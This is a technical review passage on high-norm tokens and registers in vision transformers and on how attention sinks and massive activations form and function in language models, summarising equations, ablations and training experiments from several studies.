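In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled the DINOv2 approach up to about 7 billion parameters. Without registers, high-norm patches appeared again, mostly in the background. The researchers compared three remedies after 150,000 training steps, whereas the full run took more than a million.

One of the alternatives to registers, an attention bias, gives each head a learned key $k'$ and value $v'$ that do not belong to any token. With $s_{ij}$ as the usual score and $s'_i = q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d}$, the head's output at position $i$ becomes

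$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j + e^{s'_i}\, v'}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s'_i}}.$$

So a head can give part of its attention to the extra key instead of a patch. The other alternative, which Siméoni and colleagues call value gating, leaves the attention weights unchanged and adds a learned vector to the head's output.

| Remedy | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (ADE20k) | High-norm patches |
|---|---|---|---|
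| None | 86.4 | 53.2 | Present |
| Four registers | 86.6 | 53.0 | Removed |
| Attention bias | 86.5 | 52.7 | Some remain |
| Value gating | 86.3 | 52.2 | No clear outliers, but longer vectors overall |

Registers again removed the high-norm patches, but this time segmentation did not improve, so removing these patches does not always help. The differences are small and training was still at an early stage, so registers could still be useful for dense tasks at this size. Siméoni and colleagues nevertheless used four registers in the final model.

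Patches can also lose local information without becoming high-norm, and registers did not prevent this in the main training run. Segmentation began to get worse after about 200,000 steps, while classification kept improving. The patch norms remained stable, but the patch vectors grew more similar to the class token's vector, and the vectors of unrelated patches began to resemble each other. Siméoni and colleagues countered this with an extra training objective that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model.

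Even with registers, the 7-billion-parameter models developed a second kind of outlier, in which a few coordinates had very large values at every patch of every image. Suppressing these coordinates during training reduced performance, but removing them after training made little difference.

### A retest across architectures

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, tested the original claims on publicly available versions of the same four model families. They also included two hierarchical designs that have no class token, Swin and PVT. Swin restricts attention to local windows, and PVT reduces the image's resolution in stages.

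High-norm tokens have been found in small models as well as large ones. The base-size OpenCLIP model had token vectors with higher norms than the much larger OpenCLIP-H, whereas the small and base versions of DINOv2 had no clear outliers. Darcet and colleagues had also seen artifacts in base-size OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models, so the size threshold they reported seems to be specific to DINOv2.

Bright spots in an attention map and long output vectors do not always coincide. In DINOv2-L, Baxevanakis and colleagues found strong spots in the attention maps, while the norms of the output vectors looked much more even. Jiang and colleagues found that the longest vectors in this model shrink in the last layer, so they measured norms one layer earlier. This shrinking may explain the mismatch, because the last layer's attention depends on the vectors that enter it, which may still be long.

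For the probes, Baxevanakis and colleagues treated the longest 2% of patch vectors in each model as high-norm. Each cell below gives the result for normal patches, then for high-norm ones.

| Model | Position accuracy (%) | Pixel error | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-g | 45.5 / 7.6 | 337 / 926 | 50.0 / 68.3 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5 / 7.1 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2 / 79.0 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 / 8.2 | 573 / 984 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
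| DINOv2-S | 28.1 / 19.2 | 383 / 522 | 55.6 / 57.0 |
| Swin-S | 19.4 / 13.4 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1 / 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8 / 100.0 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3 / 63.5 |

In the first three models, high-norm patches are better for classification and worse for reconstructing pixels, as Darcet and colleagues found. The loss of position information is clear only in DINOv2-g, because the DeiT and OpenCLIP probes rarely identified the position of any patch. In OpenCLIP-B, the probe predicted the exact position slightly more often for high-norm patches, though its average error was larger.

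In DINOv2-S, the 2% of tokens with the longest vectors are not real outliers, and they have almost no advantage in classification. This suggests that the larger advantage in the first three models is connected with unusually long vectors.

The two hierarchical models, Swin and PVT, do not fit the original account. Swin's high-norm patches are better than its other patches for reconstructing pixels. PVT's are worse for classification, and they do not resemble their neighbours more than other patches do. PVT's perfect score for position might mean only that its highest-norm vectors always occur in the same place.

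Baxevanakis and colleagues also compared public DINOv2 models with and without registers. The models with registers were 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet at all four sizes. But the small and base models, which had no clear high-norm patches to remove, gained about as much as the giant one. The gain therefore probably comes from something other than removing these patches, such as the extra computation that registers allow or differences between training runs.

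### Whether high-norm tokens work as storage

If a model uses high-norm tokens to store information about an image, changing that information should affect what other tokens compute from it. None of the probes tests this. Some of the other results suggest that at least part of these tokens' function does not require storing information.

An attention bias has the same key and value for every image, so it cannot store information about a particular one. In the DINOv3 comparison, it still removed many high-norm patches and came within 0.3 points of registers on both tests. Jiang and colleagues also report that the activations in OpenCLIP can take the form of an attention bias instead of being in a token. High-norm tokens may therefore serve partly as a fixed place for heads to direct attention. But the high-norm patches that remained in DINOv3 with the bias might have a different function.

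The information in registers also seems largely redundant. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained classifiers on the class token and the average patch vector, then added the registers as further input. Accuracy fell slightly for the small and base DINOv2 models and rose by 0.1 points for the large one.

A token can also acquire global information without being trained to store it. Jiang and colleagues' test-time register starts as a vector of zeros, but a probe applied to it at the end of the network classified ImageNet photographs with 84.5% accuracy, the same as a probe applied to the high-norm patches that the register replaced. The model may use this information, or the token may only accumulate it by attending to the rest of the image.

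The choice of patches is less orderly than the idea of recycling redundant ones suggests. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) took two crops of each image, one shifted from the other by one patch horizontally and vertically. The patches in the overlap had identical pixels in both crops, but the high-norm tokens often appeared in different places. In the base-size CLIP model, the class token's attention to high-norm patches moved by an average of 5.4 patch widths between crops, compared with 2.5 for its attention to other patches. Whether a patch becomes high-norm therefore depends on its position and surroundings as well as its content.

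Ro and colleagues then applied a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a vector down into a small number of active features, to the final patch vectors of three CLIP models. The features whose location changed most between crops were far more active in high-norm tokens than elsewhere. Removing these features did not reduce a linear classifier's ImageNet accuracy in any of the models. In the base-size model, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.5%.

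This result seems to conflict with the 20% drop that Jiang and colleagues observed when they switched off the register neurons. Timing probably explains the difference. Ro and colleagues edited the vectors after the network had finished processing the image, while Jiang and colleagues intervened partway through. The long vectors could be necessary for computation in later layers even if a classifier does not need their final contents.

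## How attention sinks form in language models

In language models, too, a few tokens have much longer vectors than the rest. The longest vector usually belongs to the first token in the text, whatever that token is, and many heads attend mostly to that token. Researchers described this heavy attention in 2023 and linked it to the long vectors a few months later. They have since explained how an extreme vector can attract attention, and found models in which the heavy attention appears without such a vector.

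### The discovery of attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, wanted to run language models on conversations of unlimited length. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with the text. Keeping only the most recent tokens saved memory but made predictions much worse. With only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book in its cache, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) of 5,158. With the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40.

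The content of those four tokens hardly mattered. When line breaks replaced them, perplexity was 5.60. The model evidently depended on having tokens at the start of the text to attend to. In Llama-2-7B, the heads attended heavily to the first token in every layer after the second. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks.

Deleting a sink harms the model because a head's attention weights must still sum to 1. If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among the others, deleting the first token makes the other weights ten times as large. A head that had added very little to the residual stream then adds much more.

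Models differ in how much they depend on the first tokens. Without them, perplexity rose from about 15 to 460 in MPT-7B, but only from 12 to 18 in Falcon-7B.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, examined individual numbers in the residual stream. In LLaMA2-7B, the vectors of a short sentence contain about 40,000 numbers, and at most four of them are thousands of times larger than the median. They call a number a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median.

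| Model | Two largest magnitudes | Median | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | First token; first full stop or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | First token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | First token; punctuation; some words such as "and" and "of" |

The coordinates are the same for every input. The values can be much larger than this. In LLaMA2-70B they exceed 15,000, and *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that values in Google's Gemma 3 exceeded the maximum of a common 16-bit number format, about 65,500, and became infinities.

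Massive activations differ from the outlier features that researchers described earlier, which are coordinates with large values at many tokens. LLaMA2-7B has ten such features, and none of them is coordinate 1415 or 2533.

To test whether massive activations matter, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them once, in the layer where they first appear. Setting the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero made perplexity infinite and reduced average accuracy on five question sets from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect. Setting the massive activations to their averages over 100 texts had almost no effect, with an accuracy of 68.94%. This gap between zero and mean ablation is typical of values that hardly vary with the input, and the researchers conclude that massive activations act as constants the model has stored in the residual stream.

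In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear in the output of layer 2. From layer 3 on, attention concentrates on the tokens that carry them, which include the first token and the first full stop.

### From the first token to a massive activation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how this happens in seven Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it an attention weight of exactly 1. If $\tilde h_1$ is the first token's vector after normalization, the attention block adds

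$$\sum_{m} W_{OV}^{(m)}\, \tilde h_1,$$

where $W_{OV}^{(m)}$ is the value-output matrix of head $m$. No attention pattern enters this expression, so the block applies the same linear map to the first token of every text. At later positions, the output also depends on the other tokens and on how much attention each receives.

In a trained model, this map turns the first token's vector towards a particular direction, the trigger direction, whatever the token is. When researchers tried every token in each model's vocabulary in the first position, between 98.4% and 99.9% developed massive activations. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose vectors had hardly changed since the start of training. In other positions, the same tokens rarely developed massive activations.

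Full stops and line breaks can become attention sinks in a similar way. In early layers, many heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself, even though earlier tokens are available, so their output is again close to a fixed linear map of the token's own representation.

An early feed-forward block then amplifies whatever lies along the trigger direction. In these models, the block computes

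$$F(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\tilde h)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$ is close to $x$ when $x$ is large and positive. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that it barely changes its input for the tokens in question. Each intermediate number is then a product of two linear functions of $\tilde h$, which makes the output quadratic. For coordinate $k$,

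$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \tilde h^\top S_k\, \tilde h \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top \tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta.$$

Here $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix that combines the block's weights, $\lambda_k$ is its dominant eigenvalue, the unit vector $s$ is the trigger direction, $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $\tilde h$, and $d$ is the dimension of the residual stream. The last step holds because normalization makes the squared length of $\tilde h$ equal to $d$.

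Squaring makes the amplification selective. With $d = 4{,}096$, a token whose vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the trigger direction gets an output of $1{,}024\,\lambda_k$, while one with a tenth of that cosine, 0.05, gets a hundredth of that output, about $10\,\lambda_k$.

Only a few coordinates have a matrix $S_k$ with a very large eigenvalue, which explains why massive activations occur in so few of them. These coordinates also share nearly the same trigger direction, so they become extreme together, and the values of $\lambda_k$ determine their proportions. Register neurons in vision models have a similar role.

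Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report that a single coordinate of the block's input controls whether massive activations appear, and that its position is fixed for each model. Once this coordinate is large enough (or, in some models, small enough), the output approaches a quadratic mixture of a few columns of $W_{\text{down}}$, which already have the shape of massive activations. If this is right, the trigger direction probably lies mostly along one coordinate.

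The massive activations persist in the residual stream because later blocks add to the stream rather than overwriting it. A block in the middle of the network typically changes the affected coordinates by only a hundredth to a thousandth of their value. Near the end, one or a few blocks add values of about the same size and opposite sign, which cancels the massive activations before the model makes its prediction. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, they appear in layer 2 and disappear in layer 31.

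### From a massive activation to a sink

Each attention block normalizes the vectors it reads, so a head never sees a value in the thousands. The normalization in these models, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by $\sqrt{d}$:

$$\tilde h = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which the formula leaves out. It removes the extreme length, but a massive activation still affects the result because it makes all the other coordinates tiny by comparison. An example with four coordinates shows this effect.

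| Token | Before normalization | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| First token of text A | (800, −600, 3, −1) | (1.60, −1.20, 0.01, 0.00) |
| First token of text B | (1,600, −1,200, −2, 5) | (1.60, −1.20, 0.00, 0.01) |
| Ordinary token | (3, −1, 2, 1) | (1.55, −0.52, 1.03, 0.52) |

The vectors of the two first tokens differ in their last two coordinates, which hold token-specific information, and one vector is twice as long as the other. After normalization, they are almost identical. Only the ratio between the two massive activations still matters, and that ratio is nearly constant in trained models. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors of tokens with massive activations point in clearly different directions before the amplifying block but have cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

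A head computes its keys from these normalized vectors, so tokens with massive activations have nearly the same key in every text. This key combines only a few rows of the key matrix, one for each extreme coordinate. The researchers found that such keys typically vary in only one or two dimensions, while ordinary keys occupy a much larger region. During training, a head can therefore learn queries that match the fixed key better than ordinary keys in any text. The first token then scores much higher than the others and becomes the head's attention sink. In other heads, the queries are about as close to ordinary keys as to the fixed one, and attention depends on the content.

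The sink's values also come from the nearly constant vector, so a head that attends to the sink adds almost the same vector each time. This fits the earlier finding that a model works normally when its massive activations are set to their averages.

### Training models without massive activations

Sinks form this way in existing models, but this does not show that a model needs massive activations to form them. To test this, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. The standard version has 7 billion parameters and 32 heads per layer, and each head's queries and keys have 128 dimensions.

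They measured sinks with the sink ratio. Let $a_{t,k}$ be the attention weight that position $t$ gives to position $k$. The average attention that position $k$ receives from a head in a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{t,k}.$$

A head has a sink if $\alpha_k$ exceeds 0.3 for some position in the first half of the text, and the sink ratio is the share of all heads that have one. The texts were 64 tokens long. If every position spread its attention evenly over the tokens it can see, the first token would receive 0.074 on average, so the threshold is about four times that.

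| Change to the model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra normalization, with only queries and keys normalized at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Older feed-forward design (GeLU) | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
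| Single linear layer as feed-forward block | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention layers in place of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Head dimension 32 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
| Head dimension 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Head dimension 8, with 512 heads | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |

An extra normalization limits how much a block can add to the residual stream. It reduced the largest activation by 86%, to 520, but hardly changed the sink ratio. Because 520 is still large, the next two rows are better evidence that sinks can form without massive activations. In one of them, the largest activation was 92, below the threshold of 100 for a massive activation, and 42.0% of heads still had sinks.

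DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that squashes each coordinate separately, so a huge value in one coordinate cannot shrink the others. This rules out the route from a massive activation to a nearly constant vector. Yet the model with DynamicTanh had more sinks than the standard one, again at the first token. The researchers say it must use other strategies to single out that token, but they do not identify them.

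Sinks therefore do not require massive activations. The three models with altered normalization also had perplexity no worse than the standard model's. Although deleting massive activations from a model that has developed them makes it break down, a model that never develops them can perform equally well.

The feed-forward design affects how massive activations form. The two nonlinear designs can create them in a single step, whereas linear and attention-only models must build them up over several layers and reach lower values. Attention sinks formed in all of these models.

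Head dimension had the largest effect on sinks in these comparisons. Sun, Canziani and colleagues' explanation is that a head with few dimensions has less room to keep the sink's key apart from all the others. However, shrinking each head also shrinks the attention block, and the model with a head dimension of 8 had the second-worst perplexity in the table. The model in the last row controls for this by using 512 small heads, so its attention block has as many dimensions in total as the standard model's. Its sink ratio was still only 11.0%. Its largest activation was more than twice as high as in the model with the extra normalization, so large activations are not enough to make sinks common either.

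The researchers report one result per design and don't report how much results vary between training runs, so small differences, such as 46.0% versus 44.7%, mean little. The main conclusion depends on much larger differences. The researchers also suppressed sinks by gating the heads' outputs or by changing the context lengths used in training, which is relevant to what the sinks are for.

### The layer where massive activations appear

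Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, looked for the origin of massive activations in ten models. In each, the activations appeared abruptly in one early layer, between layers 2 and 7. For Qwen3-8B this was layer 7, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues also identified.

In the related Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues removed parts of that layer. When they removed the normalization before the feed-forward block, massive activations still appeared but were much smaller. This is partly because the normalization's learned factors are large in the coordinates where the first token's vector is concentrated, which gives the feed-forward block an unusually strong input. When they removed the feed-forward block itself, massive activations appeared in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones. Shi and colleagues consider this block the main source of massive activations,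 but their result suggests that other parts of the network can also start the process.

Shi and colleagues found clear sinks in the layers after the one where massive activations emerge, and infer that massive activations, not the softmax, cause the sinks. This may explain most sinks in the models they studied, but it isn't true in general, because some models have sinks without massive activations. They also observed some sink attention in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the same layer where the massive activation emerges. Attention comes before the feed-forward block within a layer, so the massive activation cannot have caused it. They suggest that the first token's vector already has a fixed direction by then, and that the feed-forward block only makes it longer.

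Intervening on the massive activations is a more direct test. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) first compared three models by the layers where massive activations and sink attention each increase most. He then held the three most extreme coordinates at zero or at their median throughout the network and measured how much attention the first token still received.

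| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-410m | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive activations precede the sink by | 2 layers | 1 layer | 0 layers |
| Attention to the first token, intact | 0.547 | 0.640 | 0.675 |
| Attention to the first token, coordinates held | 0.550 | 0.713 | 0.049 |
| Loss, intact | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Loss, coordinates held | 8.3 | 9.2 | 14.1 |

In Llama-3-8B, the sink almost disappeared. The attention that had gone to the first token spread out over the text, while heads gave about as much attention as before to the current and previous tokens. Holding three random coordinates had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that Llama's sinks depend on its massive activations.

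The sinks survived in GPT-2 and Pythia, although massive activations appeared before them in both models. The order across layers therefore does not establish that massive activations cause sinks. Li attributes the difference from Llama to architecture. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, an older form of normalization that also subtracts the average of the coordinates, and they encode token positions differently from Llama. But the three models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate any one of these factors, and Li used only eight texts.

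The loss rose sharply in all three models, so massive activations must affect something besides the sink in GPT-2 and Pythia. Part of the increase could come from normalization. In the four-coordinate example, setting the two massive activations of text A to zero leaves (0, 0, 3, −1), which normalization turns into (0, 0, 1.90, −0.63). Every later block would then receive a strong signal from coordinates that are normally almost zero after normalization.

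### How massive activations grow during training

The affected coordinates are the same for every input to a trained model, but which ones they are depends on chance in training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three Pythia-410m models that differed only in random seed. The three largest coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in one model, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first model, the same three coordinates were the largest from early in training, at about step 4,000 of 143,000, until the end.

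A possible reason for the growth is that it protects the sink token from large gradients, the signals that tell each weight how to change. McClendon and colleagues build on this explanation, which Chen, Lin and Yao proposed in 2026. Because many later positions attend to the sink, gradients from all of them accumulate there. When a gradient passes back through normalization, it shrinks in proportion to

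$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(h) = \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{d}},$$

so a longer vector receives a smaller gradient. On this account, the sink comes first in training and the massive activation is a response to it, the reverse of the order in which a finished Llama model computes them. Chen and colleagues reduced the gradient through the values by other means, and report that this suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place.

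McClendon and colleagues tested whether the gradient shrinks as $1/\mathrm{rms}(h)$ by removing one large coordinate at a time in a small model with 51 million parameters. If it does, the gradient's size multiplied by $\mathrm{rms}(h)$ should stay constant, and the product stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. Removing even the largest coordinate changed $\mathrm{rms}(h)$ by only about 5%, so the test covers a narrow range, but it suggests that the total length of the vector matters more than any single coordinate.

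Protection from gradients would explain why the vector grows, but not why it stops growing. McClendon and colleagues attribute the limit to weight decay, a common part of training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. They continued training the small model from a point near the peak, with and without weight decay. The median size of the sink token's coordinates fell by 11% with weight decay at a constant learning rate, but kept rising without it.

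They describe the peak as a balance. Let $m$ be the size of the massive activation, and assume that it is proportional to the length of the weights that write it. If the push from training weakens as $c/m$ for some constant $c$, while weight decay with strength $\lambda$ pulls back in proportion to $\lambda m$, growth stops when

$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \sqrt{c/\lambda}.$$

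Quadrupling weight decay should then halve the peak. In runs with $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 0.4, peak size did follow $\lambda^{-1/2}$ closely, but the researchers had chosen the form $c/m$ to fit this result, so the agreement does not confirm that form. Growth before the peak is a better test. While weight decay is still negligible, a push of $c/m$ should make $m$ grow in proportion to the square root of training time, and the length of the writing weights did grow that way.

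The balance does not explain the decline after the peak. In the small model with $\lambda = 0.1$, the activation shrank even though the writing weights that produced it kept getting longer, from 10.8 to 11.5, and the researchers do not know why.

These interventions used a model far smaller than those in practical use, but the 7-billion-parameter experiments support the same conclusion. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their standard model without weight decay, its largest activation rose to 12,275, about three times the usual value, and its sink ratio fell to 33.8%. Training on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion lowered the largest activation to 1,848 and raised the sink ratio to 63.3%, so sinks can become more common while massive activations shrink.

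Late in training, the length of the sink token's vector becomes concentrated in fewer coordinates. In Pythia-410m, the top three accounted for 55% of the vector's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at the end, mainly because the other coordinates shrank. At step 16,000, zeroing one of the three lowered the average attention to the first token by at most 0.015, while zeroing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. This suggests that the three coordinates can partly replace one another. Li held the same three fixed in the finished model, and attention to the first token did not fall. Pythia's sink may therefore depend less on these coordinates by the end of training, even though they make up almost the whole vector, but the two experiments used different texts and only a few of them.

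## What heads gain by attending to a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found attention sinks in most of the designs they trained, including those without massive activations. Heads therefore seem to gain something by attending to a token regardless of its content. According to the no-op account, a head with nothing useful to add attends to a token whose value vector is near zero, which leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. According to the broadcast account, the sink's value vector has ordinary size, and the head adds much the same vector at many positions.

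### Why softmax heads need a sink to do nothing

Barbero and colleagues (2025) found a head in Gemma 7B that illustrates the no-op account by responding to apostrophes and otherwise attending to the start marker. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) bases an artificial task on this kind of behaviour and proves that a softmax head can solve it only with a sink.

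Each sequence in the task begins with a start marker and contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the token vectors after the start marker, up to and including the trigger's. At every other position it must output zero. Three coordinates of each vector show whether the token is the start marker, the trigger or an ordinary token. The remaining coordinates hold random content, except at the start marker, where they are zero.

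The theorem covers a single softmax head with no residual connection or feed-forward block. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta > 0$ such that every head with an error of at most $\eta$ satisfies

$$\alpha_{i,1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

at all non-trigger positions $i$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\alpha_{i,1}$ is the attention weight on the start marker, and the error is the largest one over all possible sequences and positions.

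The first two positions show why. Let $V$ be the head's value-output matrix and $e_1$ the vector of the start marker. The first position can attend only to itself, so the head outputs $Ve_1$ there, which must be close to zero. If the second position holds an ordinary token $z$, the output is

$$\alpha_{2,1} V e_1 + \alpha_{2,2} V z \approx \alpha_{2,2} V z.$$

This must also be close to zero, so either $\alpha_{2,2}$ or $Vz$ must be small. But $Vz$ can be small for only a negligible share of tokens, because the next token may be a trigger, and the head must then include $z$ in the average. So $\alpha_{2,2}$ must be small, which leaves nearly all the attention on the start marker. Ran-Milo reduces longer sequences to short ones like this, using the fact that additional tokens can only lower a given token's softmax weight.

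With several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink for at least one ordinary token, without specifying which layer or token. In a trained model with four layers of four heads each, some heads had strong sinks, while one head in the last layer gave the start marker almost no attention.

As a control, Ran-Milo replaces softmax with ReLU attention, in which the weight is

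$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\max(0, s_{ij})}{i-1}$$

for positions after the first. These weights need not sum to 1. If the score $s_{ij}$ is 1 when $i$ is the trigger and $j$ is not the start marker, and 0 otherwise, the head outputs the exact average at the trigger and exactly zero elsewhere. It gives the start marker no attention at all. Models trained on 16-token sequences behaved the same way. With softmax, they gave the start marker nearly all the attention at non-trigger positions, and with ReLU they gave it almost none.

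The theorem shows that, at least in this task, the sink arises because attention weights must add up to a fixed total. It does not show that heads in language models need to keep their output that close to zero. A small unwanted output at most positions might do little harm in a real model, but the theorem's worst-case measure of error rules it out.

### Limiting how much tokens mix

According to Ran-Milo's summary, Barbero and colleagues also argue that sinks control how much information tokens exchange across the whole network, with the start marker as a stable anchor. If many heads mixed in other tokens' values in every layer, the vectors at different positions could become too similar. A head that gives 0.9 of its attention to a token with a value near zero has only 0.1 left for other tokens.

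The no-op account explains why one head needs a sink at one position, while the mixing account explains why a deep network might benefit from many sinks. Both predict heavy attention to a token with a small value vector, so observing that pattern cannot distinguish between them.

A sink with a large value can also limit mixing. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show this with a short argument. Suppose every position gives the sink all of its attention and so receives the same vector $v$. If $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$ and $\bar x$ is the average over all positions, then

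$$(x_i + v) - (\bar x + v) = x_i - \bar x.$$

The differences between positions remain exactly as they were. Broadcasting the same vector to every token therefore does not make the tokens' vectors converge.

### Two tests for the function of a sink

Fesser and colleagues derive one test for each account. Suppose that a head gives a sink at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention from certain positions, that its output there has a length of at most $\delta$, and that no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. The length of the sink's value then satisfies

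$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The bound holds because the other tokens together contribute at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$, too little to cancel a long value vector at the sink. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $V_{\max} = 1$, the sink's value vector has length at most 0.17. A head that attends heavily to one token but outputs almost nothing must therefore have a short value vector at that token.

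The test for broadcasting looks at the head's outputs at all positions together. If nearly all attention goes to the sink, these outputs form a matrix

$$O \approx a_s v_s^\top,$$

where $a_s$ lists the weights that the positions give to the sink. Every row is a multiple of the same vector, so the matrix has a rank of approximately one. A no-op sink can also pass this test, so Fesser and colleagues call a sink broadcast-like only if its value is of ordinary size as well.

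They checked the first test on a small trained model in which some positions needed no update from attention. Those positions gave the sink 99.3% of their attention, and the others gave it 1.2%. After multiplication by the output matrix, the sink's value had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary values. Setting the sink's value to zero left the error at 0.019, whereas replacing it with an ordinary value raised the error to 0.500. Attention to the sink could evidently carry a large update, but the sink's short value prevented this.

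In a second task, a two-layer model had to add a transformed copy of one selected token to every position. Replacing the sink's value in the second layer with its value from a different sequence shifted the outputs at all positions towards that sequence's content. The cosine similarity between the actual and expected changes was 0.94, so this sink did transmit information.

Both kinds occur in DINOv2-g, the largest of the DINOv2 vision models. In its early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones. In deeper layers, the sinks typically had value vectors of ordinary length and outputs with a rank close to one. The sinks also moved from the class token in early layers to image patches in later ones.

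Fesser and colleagues then changed the sinks in pretrained vision transformers and measured the effect on the final patch vectors.

| Intervention | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | Little change | Large change |
| Use the sink's value from another image | Little change | Much smaller change than with an ordinary value |
| Use the value of an ordinary token | Large change | Large change |
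| Remove the attention to the sink | Large change | Large change |

The first column matches the no-op account. The second shows that later layers depend on what broadcast sinks contribute, and that this contribution is much the same for every image. In these heads, the sink seems to supply a learned constant more than information about the particular image. This fits the DINOv3 comparison, in which a key and value shared by all images removed many high-norm patches.

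Both kinds of sink remained in the version of DINOv2-g with registers. The registers, which are extra tokens, took over most of the attention that had gone to the class token and patches. Most of the sinks at registers had short value vectors, while a smaller group had value vectors of ordinary length and outputs of nearly rank one. Registers therefore move the sinks, which cleans up the patches but leaves what the heads do largely unchanged.

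### Replacing the sink with a gate

If heads use sinks because softmax gives them no other way to output nothing, they should stop using them once they have one. A gate provides this by multiplying a head's output by a number between 0 and 1. Let $\tilde x_i$ be the normalized vector at position $i$ and $o_i$ the output of the heads. The gated output is

$$\sigma(W_g \tilde x_i) \odot o_i,$$

where $W_g$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If the gate is near zero, the head adds nothing wherever it attends.

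Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested such gates in language models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites Qiu and colleagues' results for a model with 15 billion parameters. The share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8% when each head had its own gate, but only to 30.1% when all heads shared one.

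Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared more kinds of gate in their 7-billion-parameter models. In the table, the sink ratio is again the share of heads with a sink, and a channel is one coordinate of the heads' output.

| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Depends on the current vector, one per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Depends on the current vector, one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
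| Depends on the current vector, shared by all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed, one per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Fixed, one per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Fixed, shared by all heads | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
| Depends only on position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Depends only on the token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

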